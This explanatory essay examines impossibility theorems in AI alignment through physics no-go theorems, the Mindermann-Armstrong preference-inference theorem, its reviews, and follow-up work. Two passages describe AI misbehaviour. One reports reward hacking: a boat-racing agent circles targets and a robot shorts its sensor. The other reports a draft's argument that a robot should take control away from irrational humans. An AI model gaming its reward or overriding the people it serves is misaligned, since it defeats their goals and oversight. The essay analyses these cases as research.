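# Why impossibility theorems and negative results in AI alignment are hard to present as significant

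## What an impossibility theorem says and how its importance is judged

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people in charge of them. Much of the work is experimental, but some is mathematical and includes impossibility theorems, which physicists call no-go theorems. An impossibility theorem proves that nobody can reach a stated goal if certain assumptions hold. For example, one shows that a person's behavior alone does not reveal what the person wants. The broader term "negative result" also covers experiments in which a method or a hoped-for property fails.

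Researchers outside alignment are often said to describe these theorems as already known, trivially true or irrelevant to real systems. The people who prove them answer that the theorems show which methods cannot work and what a working method would have to add. But words like "trivial" and "irrelevant" cover several different complaints, some of them fair.

### Policies, rewards and regret

The theorems share a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the policy assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A reward function scores situations or actions. It can represent what an agent wants or what engineers train the agent toward, and the two can differ.

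Regret is how much worse a policy does, by a given reward function, than the best available policy. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the average total score that a policy $\pi$ earns under the reward function $R$, then

$$\text{regret}_R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi).$$

A delivery robot that earns 7 points a day when the best available policy would earn 10 has a regret of 3. Regret is defined only relative to a reward function. A robot with zero regret under a function that rewards only parcels delivered may have high regret under one that also penalizes trampling flower beds.

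Nobody can write down a reward function for "a good answer", so engineers who train language models often learn one from human feedback. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true goal, and it can be wrong.

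### The parts of a no-go theorem

Physicists have argued over theorems of this form for more than ninety years, and the most careful account of their structure comes from the philosophy of physics. The review *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as a formal argument that a set of assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions, "so that at least one of the assumptions must be abandoned", without specifying which.

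*No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) describes the structure in more detail. The theorem concerns a goal, such as finding a theory of a certain kind. The proof expresses physical assumptions in a mathematical structure and works within a framework, which may be pure mathematics, a particular physical theory or a simplified model. Together these imply a statement that contradicts the goal. In some cases the goal can be reached, but only by a theory that contradicts a well-supported background belief, such as an experimentally confirmed prediction.

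An alignment theorem uses the same logic, with assumptions about people, machines and data in place of the physical ones. A contradiction shows that the assumptions cannot all be true, but it does not show which to reject.

### The Coleman-Mandula theorem and supersymmetry

Dardashti's worked example comes from particle physics. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics unchanged. External symmetries act on space and time. For example, moving a laboratory, turning it, or setting it in steady motion doesn't change the laws inside it. Internal symmetries act on the type of particle. The strong nuclear force acts on protons and neutrons in the same way, so swapping one for the other makes no difference to that force.

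In the 1960s physicists wanted to merge the two kinds of symmetry into one larger symmetry. One reason was that the proton and neutron have slightly different masses. Their masses would have to be equal if applying the proton-neutron swap and a shift in spacetime in either order gave the same result. The other reason was unification. A scheme called SU(6), which mixed particle type with spin, sorted known particles into families of 35 and 56 states. Mandula (2015), in *Coleman-Mandula theorem*, calls it "strikingly successful" at grouping them. But SU(6) left out relativity, and attempts to include it kept failing.

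These failures led to theorems. William McGlinn proved one in 1964 using only group theory, under assumptions that others soon found too strict. In 1965 Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh showed that some mergers are mathematically possible, but he rejected them on physical grounds; one of them would need spacetime to have more than four dimensions. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula approached the question through the S-matrix, which describes what comes out of a collision given what went in. They assumed that relativity holds, that only finitely many types of particle lie below any given mass, that particles scatter at almost all energies, and that the scattering varies smoothly with energy and momentum. They also assumed a fifth condition, which they called "both technical and ugly". From these assumptions they proved that internal and external symmetries can be combined only if each acts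 independently of the other.

The proof starts with an arbitrary symmetry operation and narrows it until only a shift in spacetime, a rotation or change of speed, and an internal symmetry remain. Mandula explains that physicists can easily sort particles into a merged symmetry's families, but collisions and decays do not conserve the quantities that the symmetry requires them to conserve. He also notes that Eugene Wigner's 1937 model of the nucleus can consistently have a merged symmetry because it is not relativistic. The model therefore lies outside the theorem's scope, meaning the set of real systems or methods that satisfy its assumptions.

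According to Dardashti, the theorem ended the search. But between 1971 and 1974, three groups merged the two kinds of symmetry: Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov, and Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino. Coleman and Mandula had made no mistake, but their theorem relied on an assumption missing from their list of five, that symmetries take the form of a Lie algebra. A Lie algebra has rules for the difference $AB - BA$ between applying two operations in one order and in the other. The new theories instead used graded Lie algebras, which also allow rules for the sum $AB + BA$. The extra operations can turn bosons, such as the particles that carry forces, into fermions, such as the particles that make up matter, a symmetry called supersymmetry. Mathematicians had published the structure behind it in the mid-1950s, a decade before the theorem.

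The Coleman-Mandula theorem contributed less to the discovery of supersymmetry than physicists suggest when they tell this story as proof that impossibility theorems are useful. The physicist Trodden writes in *Valuing Negativity* that the assumptions of a no-go theorem are "just asking for it" in the eyes of aggressive young physicists, and supersymmetry is his main example. According to Dardashti, none of the three groups that developed supersymmetry was trying to merge internal and external symmetries, and none of their first papers cited Coleman and Mandula. Wess and Zumino noted the apparent conflict with the theorem in a footnote to a later paper. Mandula, who gives priority to 1971 work on string theory by Jean-Loup Gervais and Bunji Sakita, does not describe an attack on the theorem either.

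The theorem did prove useful afterward. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius allowed the new operations and asked what else then became possible. They followed the strategy of the 1967 proof, used its conclusion at several steps, and found that supersymmetry is the only possible addition, in a few tightly constrained forms. This is a constructive use of an impossibility theorem, in which researchers choose which assumption to drop and build a method or theory from that choice. Experiments have still found no sign of supersymmetry in nature, so this way around the theorem remains purely mathematical.

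### Four ways to respond

For Dardashti a no-go theorem opens four "methodological pathways", according to which element a researcher gives up.

Giving up the goal is the usual choice, and it is how physicists read Coleman and Mandula's theorem for years. The goal seems the natural thing to give up because it is the only piece that nobody has yet established. How much is lost depends on why people wanted it. A theorem that Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 ruled out simulating certain particles on a grid of points. This was a nuisance for people doing calculations but didn't threaten anyone's picture of the world, and physicists later avoided the problem by giving the grid an extra dimension. The loss also depends on exactly which goal the theorem rules out, since a proof against an ambitious goal does not rule out weaker ones. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems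 from a Practical Perspective*, argues that certain quantum theorems are striking when the question is what kind of theory could describe the world, but have no force when the question is whether engineers could build a classical device that reproduces quantum statistics.

A researcher may instead reject one of the physical assumptions, some of which are much better supported than others. Energy conservation has enormous evidence behind it, while other assumptions are included only because the proof needs them. Coleman and Mandula defended their smoothness condition by saying that most physicists believe it holds in the real world, and Dardashti reasonably says that this needs more discussion. Laudisa (2013), in *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, finds the main conditions of no-go theorems in quantum mechanics so controversial that he doubts the theorems' general relevance.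 A researcher can also give up less by splitting an assumption into two parts and rejecting only one.

Changing the framework is a less obvious step. Although it makes no sense to call a framework impossible, a result in one theory may not hold in another. For example, the 1967 theorem is about symmetries of the S-matrix, which need not match those of the equations in a field theory.

Researchers can also get around an impossibility theorem by changing the mathematical structure it assumes, as they did with supersymmetry. Dardashti thinks researchers neglect this option most. Experiments can show that a mathematical structure is too narrow, but they can hardly rule out every wider one, and nobody has a complete list of the candidates.

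He concludes that no-go theorems are at first best read as "go theorems", which show which approaches are still open, and that they are unreliable grounds for stopping a research program. The logical part of his argument is hard to dispute, but the historical part is weaker. The theorems he cites are ones that physicists eventually got around, and we can't tell from such a list how often attempts to get around a theorem succeed. The qualifier "at first" is also important, because each failed attempt to replace an assumption makes it more reasonable to conclude that the goal is out of reach.

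*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a doctoral thesis on AI, treats each of its sixteen formal results as an engineering specification. For example, it reads a theorem about evaluations that conflate different qualities as an instruction to measure along several dimensions. The thesis acknowledges that an impossibility result would count against this idea if its only practical lesson were to avoid the problem entirely.

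### Von Neumann's proof, "decisive" and "foolish"

Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for most measurements. A hidden-variables theory would add further facts that determine each outcome, just as the motions of individual molecules determine the pressure of a gas. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof against such theories. Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron wrote in 1963 that the proof had given a "rather decisive answer". In 1988 John Bell, by then the best-known theorist of the subject, told a magazine that it was "not merely false but foolish".

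The disagreement is hardly about the algebra. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, lay out four assumptions. Every physical quantity has an average value over a collection of systems. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even for quantities that nobody can measure together. Each quantity corresponds to an operator, the mathematical object that represents it in quantum theory, and a sum of quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators. From these von Neumann derived the standard formula for quantum averages,

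$$\text{Exp}(\mathcal{R}) = \text{Tr}(UR),$$

where $R$ is the operator for the quantity $\mathcal{R}$ and $U$ describes the collection of systems. No choice of $U$ gives every quantity a definite value at once, so no state of the kind that hidden variables require satisfies all four assumptions.

The problem is the rule about sums, as an example discussed in Bub's *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010) shows. In suitable units, a particle's spin along either of two perpendicular axes is +1 or −1, but the operator for the sum of the two spins has the possible values $+\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$. In a hidden state every quantity has one definite value, which is also its average, so the rule would require two numbers, each +1 or −1, to add up to $\pm\sqrt{2}$, which is impossible. The averages do add up correctly over the large collections that experiments deal with, and the tested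 predictions require nothing more. The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had introduced "without justification, a statement equivalent to the thesis to be proven". Her objection had little effect, and Bell made much the same point in 1966.

Bub thinks that Bell misread the proof, and Dieks (2018) agrees in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*. On their reading, the rule about averages defines "the sum" of two quantities that nobody can measure together, so it cannot be false. The proof then shows that any hidden-variable theory must give up the correspondence between quantities and operators, which is a substantial result. David Bohm's 1952 theory does give it up. In that theory, a particle can be at rest in a box while a measurement of its momentum returns a nonzero value, because the measuring process produces the value. Mermin and Schack reply that the fourth assumption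 already defines these sums, so the rule about averages is a real constraint and by far the easiest one to drop, though von Neumann never considered dropping it.

Scholars still disagree about von Neumann's result. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, suspect that the English translation contributed to the misunderstanding by rendering the German *prüfen*, to examine, as "prove". They hold that von Neumann left room for hidden variables in a vastly modified theory. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) calls the result "correct, non-circular, and interesting" but faults von Neumann for reading it as proof that quantum mechanics is complete.

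Hermann and Bell seem to be right on the narrow point, since one can drop the rule for hidden states without changing any confirmed prediction. This is compatible with Bub's conclusion that the proof excludes one definite class of theories. Much of the controversy comes from von Neumann's own wording. In his introduction he said only that hidden variables would conflict with "certain qualitative basic postulates" of quantum mechanics, but in his summary he wrote that the theory would have to be "objectively false" for hidden variables to exist. Readers who remembered the summary believed he had proved a much stronger theorem than he had.

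Even the proof's influence is disputed. Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, wrote that it had "beaten into submission" generations of graduate students. Dieks finds that leading physicists on both sides in the 1950s understood its limits, and that opponents of the orthodox view later used the supposed blunder rhetorically. Bell repaired the theorem by keeping the rule about sums only for quantities that can be measured together. With a harder argument, he still excluded hidden states of this kind for all but the simplest systems.

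### What critics mean by "trivial" and "irrelevant"

A critic who calls a theorem trivial may mean that it was already known. One can check this against the literature by comparing assumptions as well as conclusions. For example, McGlinn reached Coleman and Mandula's conclusion three years before they did, but he relied on restrictions that they did not need.

The critic may mean only that the proof is easy, which is little evidence of the theorem's importance either way. But an easy proof can still be a warning, because strong assumptions make proofs shorter. Von Neumann's derivation of his formula was straightforward. Andrew Gleason later derived the same formula from weaker assumptions, for all but the simplest systems, with an argument that Mermin and Schack call "notoriously intricate".

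Hermann raised a third kind of objection, that the theorem assumes what it concludes. Every valid proof does this in a loose sense, since its conclusion follows from its premises. The objection is serious when a single premise is about as doubtful as the conclusion, because anyone who hoped to reach the goal would have had no reason to accept that premise.

"Irrelevant" can also mean several things. Often it means that the theorem's assumptions are false of real systems, so the theorem applies to nothing, or to nothing anyone builds. Checking this requires facts about the systems, which mathematics alone can't provide.

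A critic may also object that a result is worst-case, meaning it shows that some instances of a problem are bad or hard, not that typical ones are. Even if every learning method has high regret in some environment, a given method may still have low regret in every environment where it is used. This objection loses its force when something makes the bad instances more likely to occur, as when an adversary chooses the inputs or when training itself finds the cases where a proxy is wrong.

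The remaining complaint is that nobody needed to achieve the goal in full. A proof that perfect success is impossible may still allow success good enough for any practical purpose. However difficult the proof, a defender of the theorem has to say how much of the goal is enough and show that the theorem, or a stronger version of it, rules that out as well.

The complaint a theorem attracts also depends on the reader. The sociologist Murray Davis, quoted in ODI's *Successful Communication*, observed in 1971 that people are bored by claims that affirm what they already assume ("that's obvious"), claims that do not touch their assumptions ("that's irrelevant"), and claims that flatly deny them ("that's absurd"). Three audiences could respond to the same theorem in these three ways. Trodden reports that referees have told him negative results are not interesting enough, that colleagues have similar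 complaints, and that he catches himself thinking the same way when he referees. The blogger uvdn7's post *what good are impossibility results* reproduces a 1989 passage in which the computer scientist Nancy Lynch asked the title's question about her own field.

None of this testimony concerns alignment. Evidence on whether outside researchers dismiss alignment's impossibility theorems, and whether they are wrong to, would come from what reviewers wrote about particular results, how the researchers who proved them replied, and what anyone later did with the theorems.

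## Inferring preferences from behavior: the no-free-lunch theorem and its reviewers

The reviews of one impossibility theorem in alignment are public. The theorem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes a person's actions and tries to infer the reward function behind them. People find it hard to write down what they want, but they show some of it in what they do. A machine that knew a person's goals could pursue them more skillfully than the person does, and in new settings, while one that only copied the person could do no better.

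Most methods of this kind assume that the person acts optimally or makes only random mistakes. But real mistakes follow patterns. People are overconfident, underestimate how long a task will take, and give in to temptations they had planned to resist. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked what a machine could infer if it assumed nothing about how rational the person is. They proved that behavior alone puts no limit on what the reward function might be, and argued that a preference for simple explanations does not help.

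### One choice, three explanations

The theorem models a person as a reward function $R$, with scores between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes any irrationality in how the person acts. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$, meaning this planner with this reward function would behave exactly as the person does.

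The setup gives the machine the person's entire policy, so it can predict every action perfectly and further observation would add no information. The only remaining task is to find the right pair.

Suppose a woman at a cafeteria takes the salad and leaves the cake. Here are three compatible pairs:

| Planner | Reward for salad | Reward for cake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 0.8 | 0.3 | Salad |
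| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −0.8 | −0.3 | Salad |
| Indifferent: takes the salad whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Salad |

The three pairs make the same prediction for today and for every later visit, but they differ on what a machine should order for her. It should order salad if the rewards in the top row are right, and cake if those in the middle row are right, because −0.3 is better than −0.8. If those in the bottom row are right, it doesn't matter which it orders. A machine that gets the sign wrong gives her 0.5 less reward at every lunch, and no one could detect the mistake from the record of her past lunches.

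The general theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Mindermann and Armstrong prove this in one line, by choosing the planner that ignores its input and outputs the policy, and they label the argument "Trivial proof".

Researchers already knew that behavior leaves some ambiguity about rewards. One kind is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number changes no preference. Another kind arises because a person in one environment reveals only some of their preferences. A machine can remove this ambiguity by watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward is worse, because watching the person in more environments need not remove it.

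Nobody believes that the woman hates salad and always picks what she hates most, because everyone knows enough about people in general to rule that out. The theorem is about what a machine can conclude without such knowledge.

### The regret bound

Even if a machine can't identify the reward function, engineers might hope for a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. A bound on regret limits this hope. For every policy $\pi$ that the machine could follow from a situation $s$,

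$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)(s).$$

For every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. So no policy can cut the worst-case regret by more than half.

The proof compares each reward function with its negative. Changing $R$ to $-R$ reverses the sign of every policy's total score, so what a policy gains under one it loses under the other. If $V^*_R$ is the best total available under $R$, adding the two regrets gives

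$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = V^*_R + V^*_{-R}.$$

The right side does not depend on $\pi$ and equals the regret of the worst possible policy under $R$. At least one of the regrets on the left must therefore be at least half of that. The person's behavior fits both $R$ and $-R$, so observing it rules out neither.

The cafeteria example shows that the factor of two is exact. If the two dishes can have rewards of 1 and −1, a machine that settles on either dish risks a regret of 2. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1, half the maximum, whichever dish is better. In their introduction, Mindermann and Armstrong call the potential regret "near-maximal", which is a stronger claim than the bound supports. The bound is also a worst-case result.

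They credit the bound to Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), whose *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies machines whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a boat-racing program learned to score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. In another, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. The true reward passes through an unknown "corruption function" before the machine observes it. If every corruption function is possible, the readings could be the same whether the shower is excellent and baking cakes is worthless, or the reverse. The same mirror-image argument gives the same factor of two. Everitt and colleagues call their result "not surprising", because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between what the machine observes and what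 is true.

### Wolpert's theorems and the usual reply

Both papers call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after results that the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. It is about searching for a good candidate, such as the strongest of many possible bridge designs. A search method tries candidates one at a time, never repeats one, and uses the scores so far to choose the next. Let $f$ be any way of assigning scores to candidates, and let $d$ be the list of scores that a method has found after $m$ tries. Then for any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

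$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2).$$

Every search method finds good scores equally often when averaged over all assignments of scores to candidates, with each assignment weighted equally. On that average, clever search does no better than blind search or a method that moves away from promising candidates.

Wolpert proved similar results about learning from examples. Suppose a program has to label four pictures yes or no and learns that the first three are yes. Of the sixteen possible labelings, two fit those labels, one with a yes for the fourth picture and one with a no. If both are equally likely, no rule for guessing the fourth label beats any other. The regret bound is closely related. If $R$ and $-R$ are equally likely, gains and losses cancel, so every policy has an average score of zero.

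The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all conceivable problems. Most of the assignments in Wolpert and Macready's sum are noise, in which similar bridges have unrelated strengths. Engineers' methods work because the strengths of similar real bridges are related. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), an early version of the preference theorem, accepts this reply for ordinary learning. It explains in a footnote that learning algorithms succeed because the world contains structured processes of limited complexity, which make some data sets more likely than others.

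A simplicity prior makes the reply precise by giving short descriptions more probability than long ones before any data arrive, as Occam's razor suggests. "All four are yes" is shorter than "all are yes except the fourth", so the program should guess yes. The simplicity result is meant to rule out the same reply for a machine that studies people. The reply seems to work there too, because "she likes salad and takes what she likes" sounds simpler than "she hates salad and takes what she hates". If simplicity did pick out the right pair, the theorem would be no more of an obstacle than Wolpert's have been.

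### Why simplicity does not help

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K_L(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program in the computer language $L$ that outputs $x$.

Suppose that the shortest program reproducing everything the woman would ever do is a million bits long. Any compatible pair already contains a recipe for her behavior, because applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than a million bits. But anyone who has the million-bit program can build three pairs from it by adding a few lines:

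- The indifferent planner runs the program and ignores its reward function, which is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the program would do and 0 to everything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the program would do and 0 to everything else.

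These degenerate pairs are about as short as any compatible pair can be, but their reward functions would all guide a machine badly. A zero reward function gives it no reason to do anything. The greedy planner's reward function would make it treat all of the woman's mistakes as things she wanted, and the anti-greedy planner's would make it try to do anything except what she does.

The proof needs an assumption about the programming language. A programmer could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair, and there the true pair would be the simplest of all. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by considering four operations on pairs. Three of them turn any compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth puts a minus sign on both the planner and the reward function. A language is "$c$-reasonable" if none of these operations $F_i$ ever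 adds more than $c$ bits:

$$K_L(F_i(p,R)) - K_L(p,R) \leq c.$$

In any language that is $c$-reasonable for a small $c$, the three degenerate pairs lie within $c$ bits of the simplest compatible pair, and the true pair $(p, R)$ and its double negative $(-p, -R)$ differ in length by at most $c$ bits. Assuming a small $c$ is mild, since ordinary programming languages can express a minus sign or a search for the largest value very briefly. However, there is no settled definition of a reasonable language, and the paper leaves the size of $c$ to intuition.

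A difference of a few bits can still matter. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, an explanation that is 10 bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. So the true pair could still be shorter than its negative by a useful margin. The proof shows only that this margin is no larger than the number of bits needed to write a few short operations, however much data the machine has.

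Simplicity actively misleads only if the true pair is well above the minimum length. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is, but they can't state the claim exactly, because a formal definition of the "reasonable" pair would already solve the problem. They give three arguments. First, a full account of someone's planner has to include the strength of each bias in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number change how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and between people, and one person's judgment can change with the order of the questions. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of reading preferences off behavior without finding one.

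These arguments make it likely that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest description of the behavior, which is complex too. Perhaps the shortest program that produces the woman's behavior already represents her goals and how she pursues them, in which case the true pair is barely more complex than that program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge in their draft that a simple way to get from a person's policy to that person's irrationality would undermine the argument.

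The same reasoning also seems to prove too much when applied to physics. "Events happen exactly as they do happen" fits all the evidence and is hardly longer than the shortest description of that evidence, yet physicists trust simplicity to lead them to better laws. They presumably expect the shortest description to use the real laws. There is less reason to expect the shortest description of a person to use a reward function, since a brain may not contain one, but this is a judgment about brains that the paper does not prove.

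An obvious repair, changing the measure of simplicity, can still leave degenerate pairs in place. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count a program's running time and find that the indifferent pair still scores well. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each degenerate pair has at least one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could then build other degenerate pairs that divide the complexity evenly.

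The simplicity result answers the usual reply to Wolpert when that reply relies on a general preference for short descriptions. It does not answer the objection that evolution and experience made people fairly good at getting what they want, so they are not a random sample of all possible planners. Mindermann and Armstrong would agree, but would add that this knowledge about people did not come from the behavior being explained. The bit counts matter less than the fact that a program that guesses wrongly about the fourth picture can learn its mistake when it sees the label, whereas a machine with the wrong planner and reward function predicts every action correctly, so experience never corrects it.

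### Normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong call what is missing a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a person's preference or mistake. It can't be inferred from behavior, because it distinguishes between pairs that produce the same policy. The simplest way to include one is to give some pairs more prior probability than others.

The 2017 draft describes a spelling bee contestant who has to spell "normative", begins "N... O... A...", swears, blushes and looks at the floor. A purely descriptive account treats the swearing as one more action to predict. A machine that treats signs of embarrassment as evidence of a mistake can infer that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against applying such a rule crudely, because it could produce a machine whose goal is to minimize blushing.

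In another example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only an unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want Bob to like her, take his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning hand, and call so that he wins more money. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation, and Alice is rational in both accounts. Her call doesn't show which account is right, but her reasoning could, because she estimates the probabilities from the cards in one and from Bob's manner in the other.

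*Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a follow-up post by one of the theorem's authors, develops this idea by describing a short program that scans an agent's code for a part that scores histories and a part that chooses actions using those scores. If it finds both, it outputs the scoring part as the reward function. No program can do this for all possible code, but a short one could do it for many agents, including agents far more complex than itself. A human brain has no such labeled parts, so a version for people would need many more assumptions about how people work.

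Existing methods contain normative assumptions, though their designers may not call them that. The draft discusses work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred both the biases and the food preferences of simulated diners walking past donut shops and vegetarian cafés. Their method allowed only six kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute the method's success to this restriction. They say they don't mean this as a criticism, because inference is impossible without some assumption. People must share such assumptions too, since they often agree about what someone wanted and where that person went wrong.

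Even when the split between planner and reward is correct, a machine maximizing the reward function of a person whose planner is imperfect can improve the score by overriding that person. The draft concludes that a robot that best served human preferences "should take control away from an irrational human". The formalism includes no value for making one's own decisions, so someone would have to add that too.

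### What the reviewers wrote

Mindermann and Armstrong presented *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). The conference's page for the paper includes three unsigned reviews, and the reviewers disagree.

Reviewer 1 thought the paper "makes good points" but was unsure what its main claim was. The reviewer complained that it made strong claims "with very little actual facts supporting the claims" and included no experiment with people. The reviewer also doubted the paper's impact because it offered few solutions, and added that ambiguity in the reward function was a well-known problem, and that existing methods still perform close enough to the expert and come with some guarantees.

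These complaints are not equally good. Calling the ambiguity "well known" misses the new part, because of the ambiguities already known, one was harmless and the other could be removed by using more environments. The remark about performance is better. As Reviewer 1 pointed out, people usually use inverse reinforcement learning to imitate an expert who is good at a task, and then it hardly matters whether the inferred reward function is what the expert really wanted. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later drew the same distinction between imitating people and understanding their motives. Reviewer 1 judged the theorem mainly by its relevance to imitation, but it matters for understanding motives, above all when a machine is supposed to do better than the person it learned from.

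The paper sketches one solution in an appendix and promises more. Everitt and colleagues had given readers more guidance on what to do next after proving their own theorem. They assumed that the designers can vouch for some states and that only a limited number of the others give false readings. A standard learning agent can still fail badly under these conditions, so they examined two remedies. One is to give the agent information about a state from sources other than that state. The other is to have it choose at random among states with high observed reward instead of choosing the one with the highest.

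Reviewer 2 praised the paper's "excellent quality, originality, and significance". This reviewer liked that the setup was general enough to cover many existing frameworks, and read the theorems as a theoretical reason to do more work on modeling human irrationality. The reviewer criticized only a few typographical errors and one confusing function in a proof.

Reviewer 3, who wrote the most searching review, called the simplicity result "a novel and important insight" but objected to the treatment of almost everything else. The reviewer wrote that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound, and that the submission called its own version "analogous" when the statement and assumptions were the same. The reviewer also asked how the new proof improved on the old one.

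The objection to the simplicity result concerned its constants. At that stage the draft presented the greater complexity of the true pair as a theorem. It used a function $B$, which records how far each of the person's actions falls short of the best immediate reward, and assumed that describing the policy together with $B$ takes more than $5C$ bits beyond the policy alone. Here $C$ is a constant large enough to cover several small programming costs. The reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified and thought the 5 "seemingly contrived". The draft shows that 4 of the 5 come from the degenerate pairs, which can be up to $4C$ bits longer than the policy, and the last from computing $B$. This accounting is ordinary, but it means the theorem assumes very nearly what it concludes.

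Reviewer 3 also noticed that a companion theorem was weak if $C$ was large. It showed only that the degenerate pairs were among the $N$ simplest pairs, where $N$ grows as $2^{4C}$. If $C$ were 100 bits, $2^{4C}$ would be about $10^{120}$. The reviewer asked for an upper limit on $C$, but thought the central claim "probably still holds".

After the authors replied, the reviewer updated the review and raised the score, convinced by their explanation of why $B$ should be complex but not by their defense of the regret bound. The authors had said that the setting of Everitt and colleagues was "unrelated to reward inference". The reviewer answered that the earlier paper was about exactly that, with the planner now taking the place of the corruption function. The reviewer advised putting less emphasis on the no-free-lunch theorem and more on the simplicity result, "the main novel and impactful contribution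 of the paper".

Reviewer 3 was right about the bound, and Mindermann and Armstrong seem to have largely agreed. In the 2017 draft, they give their own proof and call the no-free-lunch theorem their main result. In the published version, they attribute the bound to Everitt and colleagues, though they keep the word "analogous", and call the simplicity result their main result. They also drop the function $B$ and the constant $5C$, and the claim these supported becomes the conjecture. The published paper therefore proves less than the draft claimed, but its assumptions are easier to accept.

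The NIPS reviews only partly support the idea that outsiders dismiss such theorems. One of the three reviewers doubted the paper's significance, and the conference published it. A reviewer correctly complained that part of the paper was already known, but thought the rest was important.

### Who used the theorem

The clearest constructive use of the theorem came within a year. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, wanted a neural network to learn a person's planner from data. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine with no model of such misjudgments might infer that the student enjoys losing sleep over deadlines. They write that the plan of learning everything from data "hits a wall" at once, citing the impossibility theorem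 and a 2015 post in which Paul Christiano made a similar point, and they then choose which assumptions to add.

"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) first assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough to identify the person's rewards, because someone who maximizes $R$ in every task behaves exactly like someone who minimizes $-R$. The paper therefore adds one of two assumptions. Either the machine knows the true rewards for some tasks and can learn from those how the person plans, or the person is close to optimal. To build in near-optimality, Shah et al. train a neural network to imitate an optimal planner before fitting it to the person's behavior.

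They tested the methods on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around small grids, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them with random noise in their choices. The score is the reward that a perfect planner earns with the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum:

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
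| Assume the person is rational with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near rational | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last two rows differ only in the normative assumption. In a more telling comparison in the paper's appendix, Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grids and used the learned models to predict what the simulated person would do. For an optimal person, the method without the rational start predicted 72.4 percent of actions, against 63.6 percent for the method with it. The method without the rational start also predicted short-sighted and overconfident people better. So the method that predicted behavior better was nearly useless as a guide to what the person wanted, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

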